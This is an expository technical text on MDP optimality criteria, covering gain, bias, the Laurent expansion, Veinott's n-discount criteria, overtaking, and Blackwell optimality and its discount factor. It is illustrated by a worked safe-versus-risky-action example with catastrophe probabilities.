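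Gain also jumps in two other places in the worked example, one of which is at a background hazard of zero. Raising ε₀ from zero to any positive number lowers the gain of "always safe" from 1 to −9 and makes the safe and risky actions tie. When the catastrophe is permanent, gain therefore clearly favors the safe action only if ε is above zero and ε₀ is exactly zero. The second condition is implausible for any physical system, since an earthquake can hit even a carefully run plant.

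A small change in the policy can also make the gain jump. An agent that takes the risky action at random once in a billion steps still enters the catastrophe eventually, so its gain is −9, the same as that of "always risky". This matters for learning programs that keep a small fixed rate of random exploration, because they never follow "always safe" exactly.

Planning for the worst case does not remove the difficulty. In a robust MDP, the planner knows only a range of possible transition probabilities and prepares for the worst of them. Grand-Clément, Petrik and Vieille (2023) point out in *Beyond discounted returns* that under average reward a worst case may not exist. Suppose that at each step an agent in normal operation moves to the permanent catastrophe with probability δ and to a permanently safe state that pays 1 with probability δ². The planner knows only that δ is between 0 and 0.1.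 As long as δ is positive, a smaller δ makes the agent more likely to end in the catastrophe, so the gain falls towards −9 as δ approaches 0. But at δ = 0 the agent stays in normal operation forever and the gain is 1. No value of δ is the worst, because for every positive value there is a smaller one with a lower gain.

### Safety as an average-reward problem

Since gain in the permanent variant depends only on the probability of catastrophe, a designer can leave out the bonus and use average-reward methods to compute safety directly. *Probabilistic Safety Guarantee for Stochastic Control Systems Using Average Reward MDPs* (Omidi, Petrik and colleagues, 2025) does this for machines subject to random disturbances. The designer lists the admissible states, and the system earns 1 for each step in an admissible state and 0 elsewhere. Every inadmissible state is absorbing, so a system that enters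 one never earns a reward again.

The gain of a policy is then the probability that the system stays safe forever. The expected reward at step t is the probability that the system is still safe at that step. This probability never rises as t grows, so it approaches a limit, the probability of never leaving the admissible states. The average of a convergent sequence approaches the same limit. *Computing Optimal Non-stationary Policies for the Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Problems* (Omidi, Begum and colleagues, 2026) proves this for all policies, including those that randomise or depend on history. Under this reward, in the worked example with a permanent catastrophe, "always safe" has a gain of 1, "always risky" has a gain of 0, and 1,000 risky steps followed by safe ones have a gain of 0.999.

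In their 2025 paper, Omidi, Petrik and their co-authors tested the method on two standard control tasks. In the double integrator, a controller sets the acceleration of an object on a line and must keep its position between 0 and 4 and its velocity between −3 and 3. In the inverted pendulum, a motor must keep a rod within 0.3 radians of upright, with an angular velocity of at most 0.6 radians per second. The researchers divided the states into grids of 161 by 161 and 201 by 201 points, allowed 81 actions, and estimated the transition probabilities by simulating each combination of state and action 100 times. They then used a linear program to find the best achievable gain from every state.

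They compared the results with a discounted method by Akametalu and colleagues, which scores a state by the smallest discounted safety margin on the path ahead. The set of states that the discounted method classed as safe changed with the discount rate. The average-reward method needed no discount rate, and its safe set agreed with that of the undiscounted version of Akametalu and colleagues' method. The 2026 follow-up paper shows that, on the pendulum, the discounted safe sets extended beyond the true one, slightly at rates of 0.1 and 0.2 and more at 0.3. From the extra states, every policy has some chance of eventually leaving the admissible region. A rate of 0.3 corresponds to γ of about 0.97 and an effective horizon of 34 steps, or 3.4 seconds of pendulum time.

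Gain also measures degrees of safety. Lowering the required chance of staying safe forever from 100% to 40% nearly doubled the number of acceptable starting states for the pendulum but added few for the double integrator. Omidi and colleagues also report that computing time rose much more slowly with the number of states for their method than for the discounted one. This result is weaker evidence about the criteria, because they solved one problem with a linear-programming package and the other by value iteration, the repeated updating of guesses described in the previous section.

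The tests use only 100 simulations per combination, which limits what they imply about rare catastrophes. An outcome with a probability of one in a million would appear in the samples for only one combination in 10,000, and the program could avoid those few. It would then report a safety probability of 1, although the true probability might be 0 because of the jump at zero. The 2026 paper cautions that its guarantees cover only the estimated model, not the original system.

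The other feature is that the simulated disturbances had a maximum size. *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions* (Wu, Ong and Xue, 2026) studies systems with known dynamics and disturbances confined to a known range. It proves that some starting state offers a positive chance of staying safe forever if and only if the safe region contains a robust invariant set, which is a set of states that no possible disturbance can force the system to leave. Without such a set, the probability of permanent safety is zero from every starting state. If the pendulum's disturbances followed a normal distribution with no cut-off, every step would carry some chance of a push large enough to end safe operation. All policies would then have a gain of zero, just as all policies tie in the worked example with a background hazard.

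Even where the method works, it accounts only for safety, so a robot that never leaves its charging station may score 1. Omidi, Petrik and their co-authors leave choosing the best-performing safe policy to future work.

### The continuity objection

Many people think it unreasonable to refuse every bonus that carries any risk of permanent disaster, however small. Drivers accept a tiny chance of a fatal accident every time they go to buy groceries. In expected utility theory, the continuity axiom, which Pitis assumed, is a formal version of this objection: if A is better than B and B is better than C, then a gamble between A and C is better than B whenever the chance of C is small enough.

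In the worked example, let A be a single bonus followed by normal operation forever, B normal operation forever without the bonus, and C the permanent catastrophe. A single risky step is in effect a gamble that yields A with probability 1 − ε and C with probability ε. Its gain is 1 − 10ε, which is less than the gain of B for every positive ε, so an agent that maximises gain always refuses the gamble.

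Maximising gain does not by itself violate the axiom. A and B both have a gain of 1, so the agent is indifferent between them and the axiom does not apply. Gain is itself an expected value, the expectation of a run's long-run average reward, and a single bonus does not change that average. The agent violates the axiom once it prefers A to B, as any sensible agent would. Wang and Atia's equations have this structure, which they describe as "gain first, bias second". The agent compares long-run rates and considers temporary rewards only when choosing among options with equal rates. Such an agent wants the bonus but will not accept any risk of permanent catastrophe to get it.

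The agent rejects every risk of permanent catastrophe, however small, only when the benefit is temporary. Suppose a single gamble would raise the reward to 1.1 per step forever, but with probability ε would cause a permanent catastrophe instead. The agent accepts this gamble when ε is below about 1%, because its gain, 1.1 − 10.1ε, then exceeds 1. The criterion can therefore be criticized for putting lasting benefits infinitely far above temporary ones, but not for forbidding all risks of catastrophe.

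### Tiny probabilities and endless runs

Philosophers have debated similar trade-offs, mostly involving tiny chances of enormous gains. In *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* (2024), Beckstead and Thomas imagine a dying person with a ticket for one more year of good life. The person can swap it for a ticket with a 99.9% chance of ten years, then swap that for one with a slightly smaller chance of a hundred years, and so on. Each swap looks attractive, but after 50,000 of them the chance of getting anything is about two in 10²². Beckstead and Thomas conclude that every theory has one of three unwelcome features. It may be reckless, giving up a sure good for an almost hopeless chance of a vast one. It may be timid, passing up gains of any size to avoid a slight increase in risk. Or it may deny that "better than" is transitive, so that A can be better than B, and B better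 than C, without A being better than C.

An agent that maximises gain is timid about temporary rewards and reckless about permanent ones. It will refuse a one-off bonus of a trillion to avoid a one-in-a-million chance of permanent catastrophe, but it will give up a sure reward of 1 per step for a one-in-a-billion chance of two billion per step forever.

Wilkinson, in *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022), accepts recklessness. He argues that any chance of winning a finite prize, however small, is better than a modest sure benefit if the prize is large enough. One of his premises is that a large enough increase in a prize can always make up for some reduction in its probability. Applied to losses, his view supports giving up a bonus to avoid a tiny chance of a sufficiently terrible outcome. But it does not support every choice that maximizes gain, because Wilkinson lets the stakes grow as the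 probability shrinks. In the permanent variant, the safe action has the higher gain however small ε becomes, even if the loss per step stays fixed at 10 or at 0.001.

Monton takes the opposite side in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019), proposing that sufficiently small probabilities be treated as zero, whatever is at stake. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon had suggested a threshold of one in 10,000. This threshold would permit the risky action every time if it were applied to each step separately, and after a million steps the chance of catastrophe would be 63%. It would not permit the policy "always risky" if it were applied to the policy as a whole, because catastrophe is certain in the long run. Anyone who rounds small probabilities down must therefore specify whether the threshold applies to a step, a day or a lifetime, and gain is especially sensitive to this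 choice.

A defender of gain can justify refusing the bonus at every positive ε only if the run never ends. In that case, any chance of losing 10 at every step forever has an infinite expected loss, which no finite bonus can offset. If only T steps remain, the expected loss from a risky step is at most εDT, so the agent should accept the bonus whenever ε is below b/(DT). This limit is positive for every finite T, so the agent satisfies continuity.

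Consider a robot that takes one step per second and will be scrapped after ten years, or about 315 million steps. If ε is one in a million, the policy that maximizes expected total reward takes the safe action until about 9,950 steps remain, then takes the risky one. Choosing actions by gain is therefore correct for all but the last three hours. If ε is one in a trillion, the expected loss from a risky step is never more than about 0.003, well below the bonus of 0.1, so the robot should take the risky action from its first day. Choosing by gain is then wrong for the full ten years.

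The problem is harder when the agent doesn't know whether the run will end. If it gives even a one-in-a-trillion probability to a run that never ends and has no background hazard, the expected loss from a single risky step is infinite again, and the agent must refuse every bonus. That probability would count as zero under Buffon's threshold, but not under Monton's, which is roughly one in two quadrillion. A planner who refuses to round small probabilities down to zero has to limit the value of an endless future in some other way, such as by discounting it.

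## Bias and the expansion in the discount factor

Two policies that differ only for a limited time have the same gain, which is why "always safe" and "always risky" tie when catastrophe is permanent and there is a background hazard. *Economic Model Predictive Control as a Solution to Markov Decision Processes* (2024) cites such ties as one reason gain-optimal policies are arguably unsuitable in practice. Discounted value can break these ties. As γ approaches 1, a policy's discounted value separates into terms of very different sizes, and gain determines only the largest.

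### Splitting the discounted value

Take a stationary policy and write its expected reward at step t as the gain g plus an excess e_t, which can be negative. In a chain that settles down, the excess shrinks towards zero. The gain arrives at every step, so its discounted value is g/(1 − γ), which equals (1 + ρ)g/ρ. The excess at step t adds γ^t × e_t. Since γ = 1/(1 + ρ), the binomial series gives

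γ^t = (1 + ρ) × [1 − (t + 1)ρ + ½(t + 1)(t + 2)ρ² − …].

Adding up all the steps and collecting the powers of ρ produces the expansion

V = (1 + ρ) × [y₋₁/ρ + y₀ + y₁ρ + y₂ρ² + …],

with these coefficients:

- y₋₁ is the gain.
- y₀ is the sum of all the excesses e_t, which is the bias.
- y₁ is minus the sum of (t + 1)e_t.
- y₂ is half the sum of (t + 1)(t + 2)e_t, and later coefficients continue the pattern with alternating signs.

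Each coefficient has one value for every starting state. The expansion is a Laurent series, which is a power series that includes negative powers. Blackwell's *Discrete Dynamic Programming* (1962) derived the first two terms, and Miller and Veinott later found the rest. Kadota's *Countable State Markovian Decision Processes Under the Doeblin Conditions* (1979) omits the factor 1 + ρ because it discounts the first reward as well.

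A single matrix generates all the coefficients after the gain. Let P be the matrix of transition probabilities under the policy, r the list of its rewards in each state, and P* the matrix of long-run shares of time, so that the gain is P*r. The deviation matrix is

H = (I − P*) + (P − P*) + (P² − P*) + …,

where I is the identity matrix. Its entry for states s and s′ is the expected number of extra visits to s′ by an agent that starts in s, compared with visiting at the long-run rate from the outset. In a chain that cycles with a fixed rhythm, this sum oscillates, and one has to average its partial sums. The formula H = (I − P + P*)⁻¹(I − P*) covers both cases. The bias is then Hr, the next coefficient is −H²r, and in general yₙ = (−1)ⁿHⁿ⁺¹r.

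A policy's bias is how much more it earns in total than it would by receiving its gain at every step. *Average Reward Adjusted Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (Schneckenreither, 2020) compares two policies with rewards of 2, 0, 2, 0, … and 0, 2, 0, 2, …. Both have a gain of 1. The first policy's total reward alternates between being 2 ahead of the second's and level with it, and their biases are 0.5 and −0.5.

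The coefficient y₁ weights each excess by its delay and reverses the sign, so it is higher when gains come early and losses come late. The weight grows roughly with the square of the delay in y₂, with the cube in y₃, and so on.

The usual equation for the bias, g + h = r + Ph, still holds after adding the same constant to h in every state, so anyone computing a bias needs to fix its zero point. Solms (2021), in *Comparing Discounted and Average-Cost Markov Decision Processes*, notes that the most common way is to set h to zero in one chosen state. This is harmless for a single policy but makes comparisons between policies unreliable. For example, if the chosen state is normal operation, every policy gets a bias of zero there. Kadota's condition P*h = 0, which makes the long-run average of the bias zero, gives the h used in the expansion.

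### The expansion for the risky policy

Suppose the catastrophe is permanent and there is no background hazard. Under "always risky", an agent in normal operation stays there for 1/ε steps on average, or a million, before spending the rest of the run in the catastrophe. Compared with the long-run shares of time, it makes a million extra visits to normal operation and a million fewer to the catastrophe. The bias is therefore 1,000,000 × 1.1 − 1,000,000 × (−9) = 10.1 million. For an agent in the catastrophe the excess is always zero, so every later coefficient is zero too. The value in normal operation is

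V = (1 + ρ) × [−9/ρ + 10.1/ε − 10.1ρ/ε² + 10.1ρ²/ε³ − …].

From the second term onwards, each term is −ρ/ε times the one before, so the series converges only if ρ is below ε, which requires an effective horizon of more than a million steps. When it converges, the terms after the first add up to 10.1/(ε + ρ). This formula is still correct when ρ is larger than ε, even though the series diverges there.

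Kadota proves that the series converges whenever ρ is below 1/(2‖H‖), where ‖H‖ is the largest absolute value of any sum of entries from a single row of H. Here ‖H‖ is 1/ε, so his result guarantees convergence only for horizons above about two million steps, which covers half of the range of ρ over which the series converges. The series needs a long horizon because the catastrophe is rare. The excess of 10.1 per step lasts a million steps on average, so late steps contribute much of the total, and the weights in y₁, y₂ and later coefficients magnify their contribution. If the catastrophe is recoverable, the series converges for all ρ below ε + q, so with q = 0.01 a horizon of about 100 steps is enough.

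People often keep only the first two terms of the expansion, g/(1 − γ) + h. The error vanishes at a rate that depends on the chain, and in the worked example it vanishes extremely slowly.

| γ | Exact value, always risky | Gain and bias terms only | Exact value, always safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 110 | 10.1 million | 100 |
| 0.99999 | 18,182 | 9.2 million | 100,000 |
| 0.999999 | −3.95 million | 1.1 million | 1 million |
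| 0.99999999 | −890.0 million | −889.9 million | 100 million |

At γ = 0.99, the short form is too high by a factor of about 92,000. Adding more terms makes the error worse, since the next term is about −103 billion and the one after that is about +1 quadrillion.

The short form can also rank the policies wrongly. "Always safe" has the higher discounted value once the horizon exceeds 10,001 steps, but a planner who used only gain and bias would prefer "always risky" up to a horizon of about 1.01 million. The true switch is at ρ = 0.0001, which is a hundred times too large for the series to converge, so adding more terms would not help locate it. The expansion shows how policies compare in the limit, but for ordinary discount factors a planner should compute the exact value.

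### Bias optimality and the hazard ratio

A policy is bias-optimal if, from every starting state, it has the highest gain and, among the policies with that gain, the highest bias. *Bellman Residual Bracketing* (2026) defines the same property by requiring that the gap between the policy's discounted value and the best achievable value go to zero in every state as γ approaches 1. If a policy has the highest gain but not the highest bias, the gap may level off at a positive number. If a policy's gain is below the highest, the gap grows without limit. According to *Issues concerning realizability of Blackwell optimal policies in reinforcement learning* (2019), every finite MDP has a bias-optimal policy.

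It matters that gain is compared before bias. Without a background hazard, "always safe" has a bias of 0 and "always risky" has a bias of 10.1 million, because the risky policy's rewards during its long period of normal operation are well above its gain of −9. The safe policy is still preferred because its gain is higher, so the biases are not compared.

With a background hazard, the gains tie and the biases decide. "Always safe" earns D = 10 per step more than its gain for 1/ε₀ steps on average, so its bias is D/ε₀. "Always risky" earns D + b more than its gain for 1/(ε₀ + ε) steps, which makes its bias (D + b)/(ε₀ + ε). The safe policy has the higher bias when

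ε/ε₀ > b/D.

The left-hand side is the proportion by which the risky action raises the hazard. The right-hand side is the bonus divided by the agent's loss per step in the catastrophe, which is 0.1/10, or 1%. The bonus justifies at most a 1% rise in the hazard, because a larger rise shortens normal operation by more than the bonus can make up.

| Background hazard ε₀ | Rise in hazard from the risky action | Bias, always safe | Bias, always risky | Better policy |
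|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000,000 | 1,000% | 100 million | 9.2 million | Safe |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10% | 1,000,000 | 918,182 | Safe |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 100,000 | 100,000 | Tie |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 10,000 | 10,090 | Risky |

At a background hazard of one in 100,000, the safe action extends normal operation from about 91,000 steps to 100,000, which is worth more than the bonuses. At one in 1,000, it adds only about one step to a period of 1,000 steps, and the risky policy collects about 100 in bonuses in that time. The discounted criterion gives the same cut-off in the limit, because its condition, εD > b(ρ + ε₀), becomes the hazard-ratio rule as ρ falls to zero.

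The rule avoids the blanket refusal of tiny risks that gain requires when there is no background hazard. With a background hazard of one in 100,000, a bias-optimal agent takes the bonus whenever ε is below one in ten million. The choice also no longer jumps when ε₀ rises from zero to a tiny positive number, because any positive ε is more than 1% of a sufficiently small ε₀ and the safe action remains optimal. Every physical system has some background hazard, so a finite tolerance for added risk is more realistic.

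Someone who applies the rule repeatedly has to update both sides of it. Suppose an operator keeps the threshold fixed at 1% and so accepts 70 risky practices in turn, each of which adds a bonus of 0.1 per step and raises the current hazard by 1%. The excess per step in normal operation rises from 10 to 17, but the hazard doubles, and the bias ends up about 15% lower than at the start. The correct threshold falls with every bonus accepted, because a catastrophe then forfeits a larger excess. After the first bonus it is 0.1/10.1, or just under 1%, so the operator should already refuse the second practice.

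### Terms after the bias

When the biases are also equal, the next coefficient, y₁, can break the tie. This happens once in the table, at a background hazard of exactly one in 10,000. Both policies have a bias of 100,000, but y₁ is about −990 million for "always risky" and −1,000 million for "always safe", so the risky policy is better at this level. It earns the same expected total excess over a slightly shorter period, so the rewards come sooner.

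A simpler case is an unavoidable loss. A machine needs one repair costing 10, which its operator can do now or at the next step. The two plans are otherwise identical, with a reward of 1 per step, so both have a gain of 1 and a bias of −10. If the operator repairs now, the only excess is −10 at step 0, so y₁ = 10. If the operator waits, the excess comes at step 1 and y₁ = 20. Waiting is better, but only by 10(1 − γ) in discounted value, which is 0.1 at γ = 0.99 and 0.00001 at γ = 0.999999.

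Veinott built these comparisons into a family of criteria in 1969. A policy is n-discount optimal, for n = −1, 0, 1 and so on, if for every other policy and every starting state

(its discounted value − the other policy's discounted value) / (1 − γ)ⁿ

has a lower limit of at least zero as γ approaches 1. For n = −1, the formula multiplies the difference by 1 − γ, so only a difference in gain survives. For n = 0, the difference stays as it is and the criterion is bias optimality. For n = 1, the formula divides by 1 − γ and brings very small differences into view. In the repair example, the difference of 10(1 − γ) vanishes at n = 0 and becomes 10 at n = 1.

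This is the same as a lexical order, the order in which a dictionary lists words. One compares gains first, then biases if the gains are equal, then y₁ if the biases are also equal, and so on up to yₙ. Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues (2026) explain why in *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality*, which uses costs instead of rewards. As ρ falls to zero, the first nonzero difference between two policies' coefficients outweighs all later differences combined, so its sign determines which policy is better. An n-discount optimal policy is therefore also optimal at every lower level. A policy optimal at every level is Blackwell optimal, which the next section discusses.

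How often a planner needs the later terms depends on the problem. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* describes a three-state example in which two policies both collect a total reward of 2 before the rewards stop, and only the n = 1 comparison separates them. A similar case arises with Schneckenreither's pair of policies, because an agent that follows the better policy could first make a single detour through the other policy's loop. It would then receive 0, 2, 2, 0, 2, 0, … instead of 2, 0, 2, 0, 2, 0, …, which gives the same total but delays the first reward of 2 by a step. With a discount factor of 0.999, his learning program estimated the two choices at 0.493 and 0.492. These were too close to rely on, so he had the program break such ties with a smaller discount factor. At 0.8 the estimates were 0.555 and 0.145.

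### Overtaking

Bias also has an interpretation without discounting, which compares policies by their total expected rewards over the first T steps when T is large. In *An Axiomatic Approach to Markov Decision Problems*, Jonsson (2017) calls a policy overtaking optimal if, from every starting state, its total expected reward minus that of any other policy has a lower limit of at least zero as T grows.

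If a chain's state distribution converges, the expected total after T steps approaches gT plus the bias, where g is the gain. Among policies with equal gains, the one with the highest bias therefore eventually has the highest expected total. At a background hazard of one in 100,000, "always risky" leads at first because of its bonuses. "Always safe" overtakes it after about 21,000 steps, and its lead then grows towards 81,818, the difference between their biases.

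Some problems have no overtaking-optimal policy. Jonsson adapts an example from Denardo and Miller (1968), in *An Optimality Condition for Discrete Dynamic Programming with no Discounting*. The agent makes one choice, at the first step, and afterwards the rewards alternate between 0 and 2 whatever it does:

- The first option yields 2, 0, 2, 0, 2, …
- The second option yields c, 2, 0, 2, 0, …

The first option's lead is 2 − c after an odd number of steps and −c after an even number. If c is between 0 and 2, the lead changes sign at every step, so neither option overtakes the other. Jonsson notes that the same problem can arise when the transitions are random. Growth economists have often used a weaker definition, under which a policy is optimal if no other policy overtakes it. Both options are then optimal, so the definition doesn't help the agent choose between them.

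Veinott solved this by averaging the lead over time. A policy is average-overtaking optimal if the average of its leads after 1, 2, …, T steps has a lower limit of at least zero as T grows. In the example, that average approaches 1 − c, so the agent should take the first option if c is below 1 and the second if c is above 1. With c = 1.5, the first option's lead alternates between 0.5 and −1.5 and averages −0.5. Denardo and Miller proved that every finite MDP has a stationary policy that satisfies Veinott's criterion.

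In finite MDPs, average-overtaking optimality and bias optimality are equivalent. Flynn's *Conditions for the Equivalence of Optimality Criteria in Dynamic Programming* shows that the equivalence can fail in models with countably infinite states, such as a queue with no maximum length. Kadota adds the condition that, under each policy, the chain has at least some fixed positive chance of being in a finite set of states after a fixed number of steps, wherever it starts. He proves that a bias-optimal stationary policy exists if this also holds uniformly across policies.

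Jonsson also asks whether an agent that does not discount could reasonably use some other criterion. He considers rankings of reward streams that satisfy five axioms:

1. Raising the reward at one or more steps, and lowering it at none, makes a stream better.
2. Swapping the rewards of two steps makes no difference.
3. If one stream is better than another when both are cut off after n steps, for every large enough n, then the whole stream is at least as good.
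4. Putting the same reward in front of two streams does not change their ranking.
5. Adding the same stream to both does not change their ranking.

He proves that if a ranking satisfies all five axioms, any stationary policy that is optimal among stationary policies under that ranking is also average-overtaking optimal among them. Gain fails the first axiom because it ignores temporary improvements. Overtaking satisfies all five, but there may be no optimal policy under it.

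The theorem gives bias optimality, and with it the hazard-ratio rule, a stronger justification than convenience as a tie-breaker. But Jonsson ranks streams of expected rewards, which assumes that the agent is risk-neutral. His axioms therefore provide no argument against giving a catastrophe more weight than its expected loss.

The second axiom, equal treatment of all dates, is also a reason not to go beyond the bias. In the repair example, paying 10 now and paying 10 at the next step differ only by a swap of two rewards, so an agent that accepts the axiom must be indifferent. An agent that uses the n = 1 comparison prefers to pay later, so it is slightly impatient. This difference matters when the rewards belong to successive generations, the case that especially interests Jonsson. A planner who gives all generations equal weight has no reason to move an unavoidable loss from one generation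 to the next, and should stop comparing at the bias.

### A lexical order has no exchange rate

An agent that uses Veinott's criteria never accepts a lower gain in return for a higher bias, whatever the amounts. Suppose a plant earns 1 per step. Rebuilding it would put it in a catastrophic state for a million steps, at a loss of 10 per step, after which it would earn 1.000000001 per step. Rebuilding raises the gain by one billionth and lowers the bias by about ten million. The lexical order ranks rebuilding higher, and would still do so if the catastrophe lasted a trillion steps. At one step per second, even after the million-step catastrophe, the plant would need more than 300 million years to catch up with what it would have earned without rebuilding.

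If the run never ends, this answer is hard to fault. After ten quadrillion steps the rebuilt plant is ahead, and its lead grows without limit. Jonsson's axioms also require rebuilding, since any ranking that satisfies them puts the stream with the higher long-run average first. Anyone who refuses to rebuild must therefore reject an axiom or deny that the run is endless. Discounting amounts to rejecting the second axiom. Most operators would more likely deny that the run is endless, because no plant lasts ten quadrillion steps.

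The lexical order also makes the hazard-ratio rule fragile. The rule applies only because both policies in the background-hazard variant have exactly the same gain. Suppose a catastrophe caused while taking the risky action leaves slightly better salvage and pays −8.999999999 per step instead of −9. "Always risky" then has a higher gain by one billionth, so the biases no longer matter. The agent should take the risky action even if ε is one half, which cuts its expected time in normal operation from 100,000 steps to about two. A modeller who estimates the rewards from data would never know them precisely enough to rule out such a difference.

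One might repair the order by treating gains as equal when they differ by less than some tolerance, but this can produce a cycle. Let the tolerance be 0.001 and consider three policies:

| Policy | Gain | Bias | Gain × 10,000 + bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0012 | 0 | 10,012 |
| B | 1.0006 | 100 | 10,106 |
| C | 1.0000 | 200 | 10,200 |

The gains of A and B differ by less than the tolerance, so B beats A on bias, and C beats B in the same way. But the gains of A and C differ by 0.0012, which is more than the tolerance, so A beats C, and whichever policy the agent picks, another one beats it.

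Using a fixed exchange rate between gain and bias avoids the cycle. In the last column, one unit of gain counts as much as 10,000 units of bias, and C ranks first. If all three chains settle down within far fewer than 10,000 steps, this ranking is close to the ranking by discounted value with an effective horizon of 10,000 steps. The planner therefore has to choose a horizon again, which the average-reward criterion was meant to make unnecessary.

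## Blackwell optimality and rare transitions

A planner who does not want to justify a particular horizon can look for a policy that is best at every sufficiently long one, an idea Blackwell introduced in 1962. A policy is Blackwell-optimal if, for some discount factor below 1, it has the highest discounted value from every starting state at that discount factor and every larger one. In the worked example with a permanent catastrophe and no background hazard, "always safe" is Blackwell-optimal because it is the best policy at every discount factor above 0.99990001.

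### Blackwell's theorem

Blackwell proved that every finite MDP has at least one such policy. This is not obvious, since the best policy might keep changing as γ approaches 1. Grand-Clément and Petrik outline a proof, based on Puterman's textbook, that rules this out:

1. For a fixed policy, the values of the states solve the linear equations (I − γP)v = r. Cramer's rule, a formula for solving linear equations, gives each value as a ratio of two determinants. Both determinants are polynomials in γ, so each value is a rational function of γ, meaning a ratio of two polynomials.
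2. The difference between two policies' values in a given state is then also a rational function. It is zero only where its numerator is zero, and a polynomial has finitely many roots unless it is zero everywhere. Two policies can therefore change order only finitely often.
3. A finite MDP has finitely many states and deterministic stationary policies, so there are finitely many crossings in total, and one of them is the last before γ = 1.
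4. A policy that is optimal at some γ beyond the last crossing stays optimal all the way up to 1, because no comparison changes sign after that point.

In the worked example, the value of "always safe" minus the value of "always risky" in normal operation is

[γ(b + εD) − b] / [(1 − γ)(1 − γ + γε)].

The denominator is positive for every γ below 1, and the numerator is a straight line whose only root is b/(b + εD). The earlier threshold calculation is therefore one case of the general result proved in *Discrete Dynamic Programming*. *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control* (2026) notes that the same argument divides the discount factors from 0 to 1 into finitely many intervals, each with its own optimal policy. The paper also extends Blackwell optimality to risk-sensitive agents.

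The theorem can fail if the agent has infinitely many actions. Suppose the risky action has an adjustable setting x between 0 and 1, which pays a bonus of 0.1x and causes a permanent catastrophe with probability x² in a million. At any interest rate ρ, every positive setting below 10,000ρ is better than zero, so "always safe" is never optimal. But any fixed positive setting becomes worse than zero once ρ is small enough. As ρ falls, the best setting approaches zero without reaching it, so no setting is Blackwell-optimal. Speeds, doses and voltages are all adjustable in this way, although the theorem would hold again for a controller with a finite number of settings.

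### What it adds to gain and bias

Boone and Tuynman (2026), in *Towards Blackwell Optimality*, call average gain "often too asymptotic" and put Blackwell optimality at the top of the hierarchy that starts with gain and bias. A Blackwell-optimal policy is optimal under every criterion in that hierarchy. Mukherjee and Kalyanakrishnan (2025), in *Efficient Computation of Blackwell Optimal Policies using Rational Functions*, compare three policies with discounted values of 5γ, 5 + 5γ and 10. All three have a gain of 0, and their biases are 5, 10 and 10. Only the third is Blackwell-optimal, because it collects the full 10 immediately. Mukherjee and Kalyanakrishnan credit Veinott with showing that finitely many criteria are enough, since in an MDP with n states, n-discount optimality already implies Blackwell optimality.

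A Blackwell-optimal policy is also optimal at every discount factor between its threshold and 1. Bias optimality doesn't guarantee this, because a bias-optimal policy can be slightly worse than another policy at every discount factor below 1. This is true of "always safe" when the catastrophe is permanent and the background hazard is exactly one in 10,000.

In the worked example, letting ρ fall to zero in the condition for discounted reward shows that "always safe" is Blackwell-optimal exactly when

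εD > b(ε₀ + q).

With the standard values of b, ε and D, the background hazard and the recovery probability must add up to less than one in 10,000.

Because gain still comes first, a Blackwell-optimal agent would also rebuild the plant from the previous section.

### The Blackwell discount factor

The definition promises that a threshold exists without giving its location. One might try to locate it by taking a Blackwell-optimal policy and finding the smallest discount factor from which that policy stays optimal. Grand-Clément and Petrik show that this is the wrong number for a planner who wants to find such a policy by solving a discounted problem. In their example, an agent chooses once among three options, with these discounted values:

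- Option 1 is worth 1.
- Option 2 is worth 6γ − 8γ².
- Option 3 is worth (8/3)γ − (16/9)γ².

Option 2 is better than option 1 when γ is between 1/4 and 1/2. Option 3 never beats option 1 but ties with it at γ = 3/4. Option 1 is the only Blackwell-optimal choice, and it is optimal at every γ from 1/2 upwards. A planner who picks γ = 3/4 because it is above 1/2 can still end up with option 3, since a solver may return either of two tied options.

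Grand-Clément and Petrik therefore define the Blackwell discount factor as the smallest number above which every discounted-optimal policy is Blackwell-optimal. They prove that it exists in every finite MDP, because it cannot exceed the last crossing in Blackwell's proof. It is 3/4 in their example and b/(b + εD) in the basic worked example.

Testing several discount factors is no substitute for knowing this number. Grand-Clément and Petrik show that for any even-sized list of discount factors, there is an MDP in which the ranking of two policies reverses at exactly those values. The worked example has only one such reversal, but a planner who tested 0.9, 0.99, 0.999 and 0.9999 would get the risky action every time and might reasonably but wrongly conclude that higher discount factors would give the same answer.

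Even when the catastrophe is not especially rare, the threshold can also be close to 1 if the two policies are nearly equal in the long run. With a recoverable catastrophe and no background hazard, the threshold interest rate is εD/b − q. If q is 0.000099, so that the average visit lasts about 10,101 steps, the agent needs a horizon of just over a million steps before the safe action is optimal. If q is 0.0001, so that the average visit lasts 10,000 steps, the risky action is optimal at every discount factor, and the Blackwell discount factor drops to zero.

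### How rare events push the bound towards 1

To use the Blackwell discount factor without already knowing the optimal policies, a planner needs an upper bound on it. Researchers derive such bounds from root separation, the study of how close together the roots of a polynomial can be.

In the basic worked example, the two policies tie when εD − bρ = 0, which becomes 1 − 10,000ρ = 0 after multiplying by 100,000. If a polynomial in ρ has integer coefficients of size at most H and a nonzero constant term, Cauchy's bound implies that it has no positive root smaller than 1/(2H). The constant term has size at least 1, and when ρ is below 1/(2H), the other terms together are too small to cancel it. Here H is 10,000, so the root must be at least 1/20,000, and it is 1/10,000. If ε were one in a billion, the equation would be 1 − 10,000,000ρ = 0. Rarer events require larger coefficients, which allow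 roots closer to zero and therefore thresholds closer to γ = 1.

A general bound has to cover every pair of policies that might matter. Grand-Clément and Petrik compare all pairs, which leads to polynomials of degree 2n − 1 for an MDP with n states. Allamigeon and colleagues need to compare only policies that differ in a single state, because any policy that is not optimal can be improved by changing its action in one state. This reduces the degree to n − 1. If the rewards are whole numbers of size at most W and all transition probabilities are fractions with the common denominator M, they prove that the threshold interest rate is at least

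1 / (4 × W × M^(n−1) × C),

where C is the number of ways to choose half of n + 1 objects, rounded down.

In the worked example, multiplying the rewards by ten makes them whole numbers and gives W = 90, with M = 1,000,000, n = 2 and C = 3. By the bound, a horizon of about 1.08 billion steps is long enough. Grand-Clément and Petrik's older formula gives about 10¹⁰⁰ steps, while the horizon actually needed is 10,001 steps. Both bounds are loose because they must hold for every MDP of the same size, including the least favourable one.

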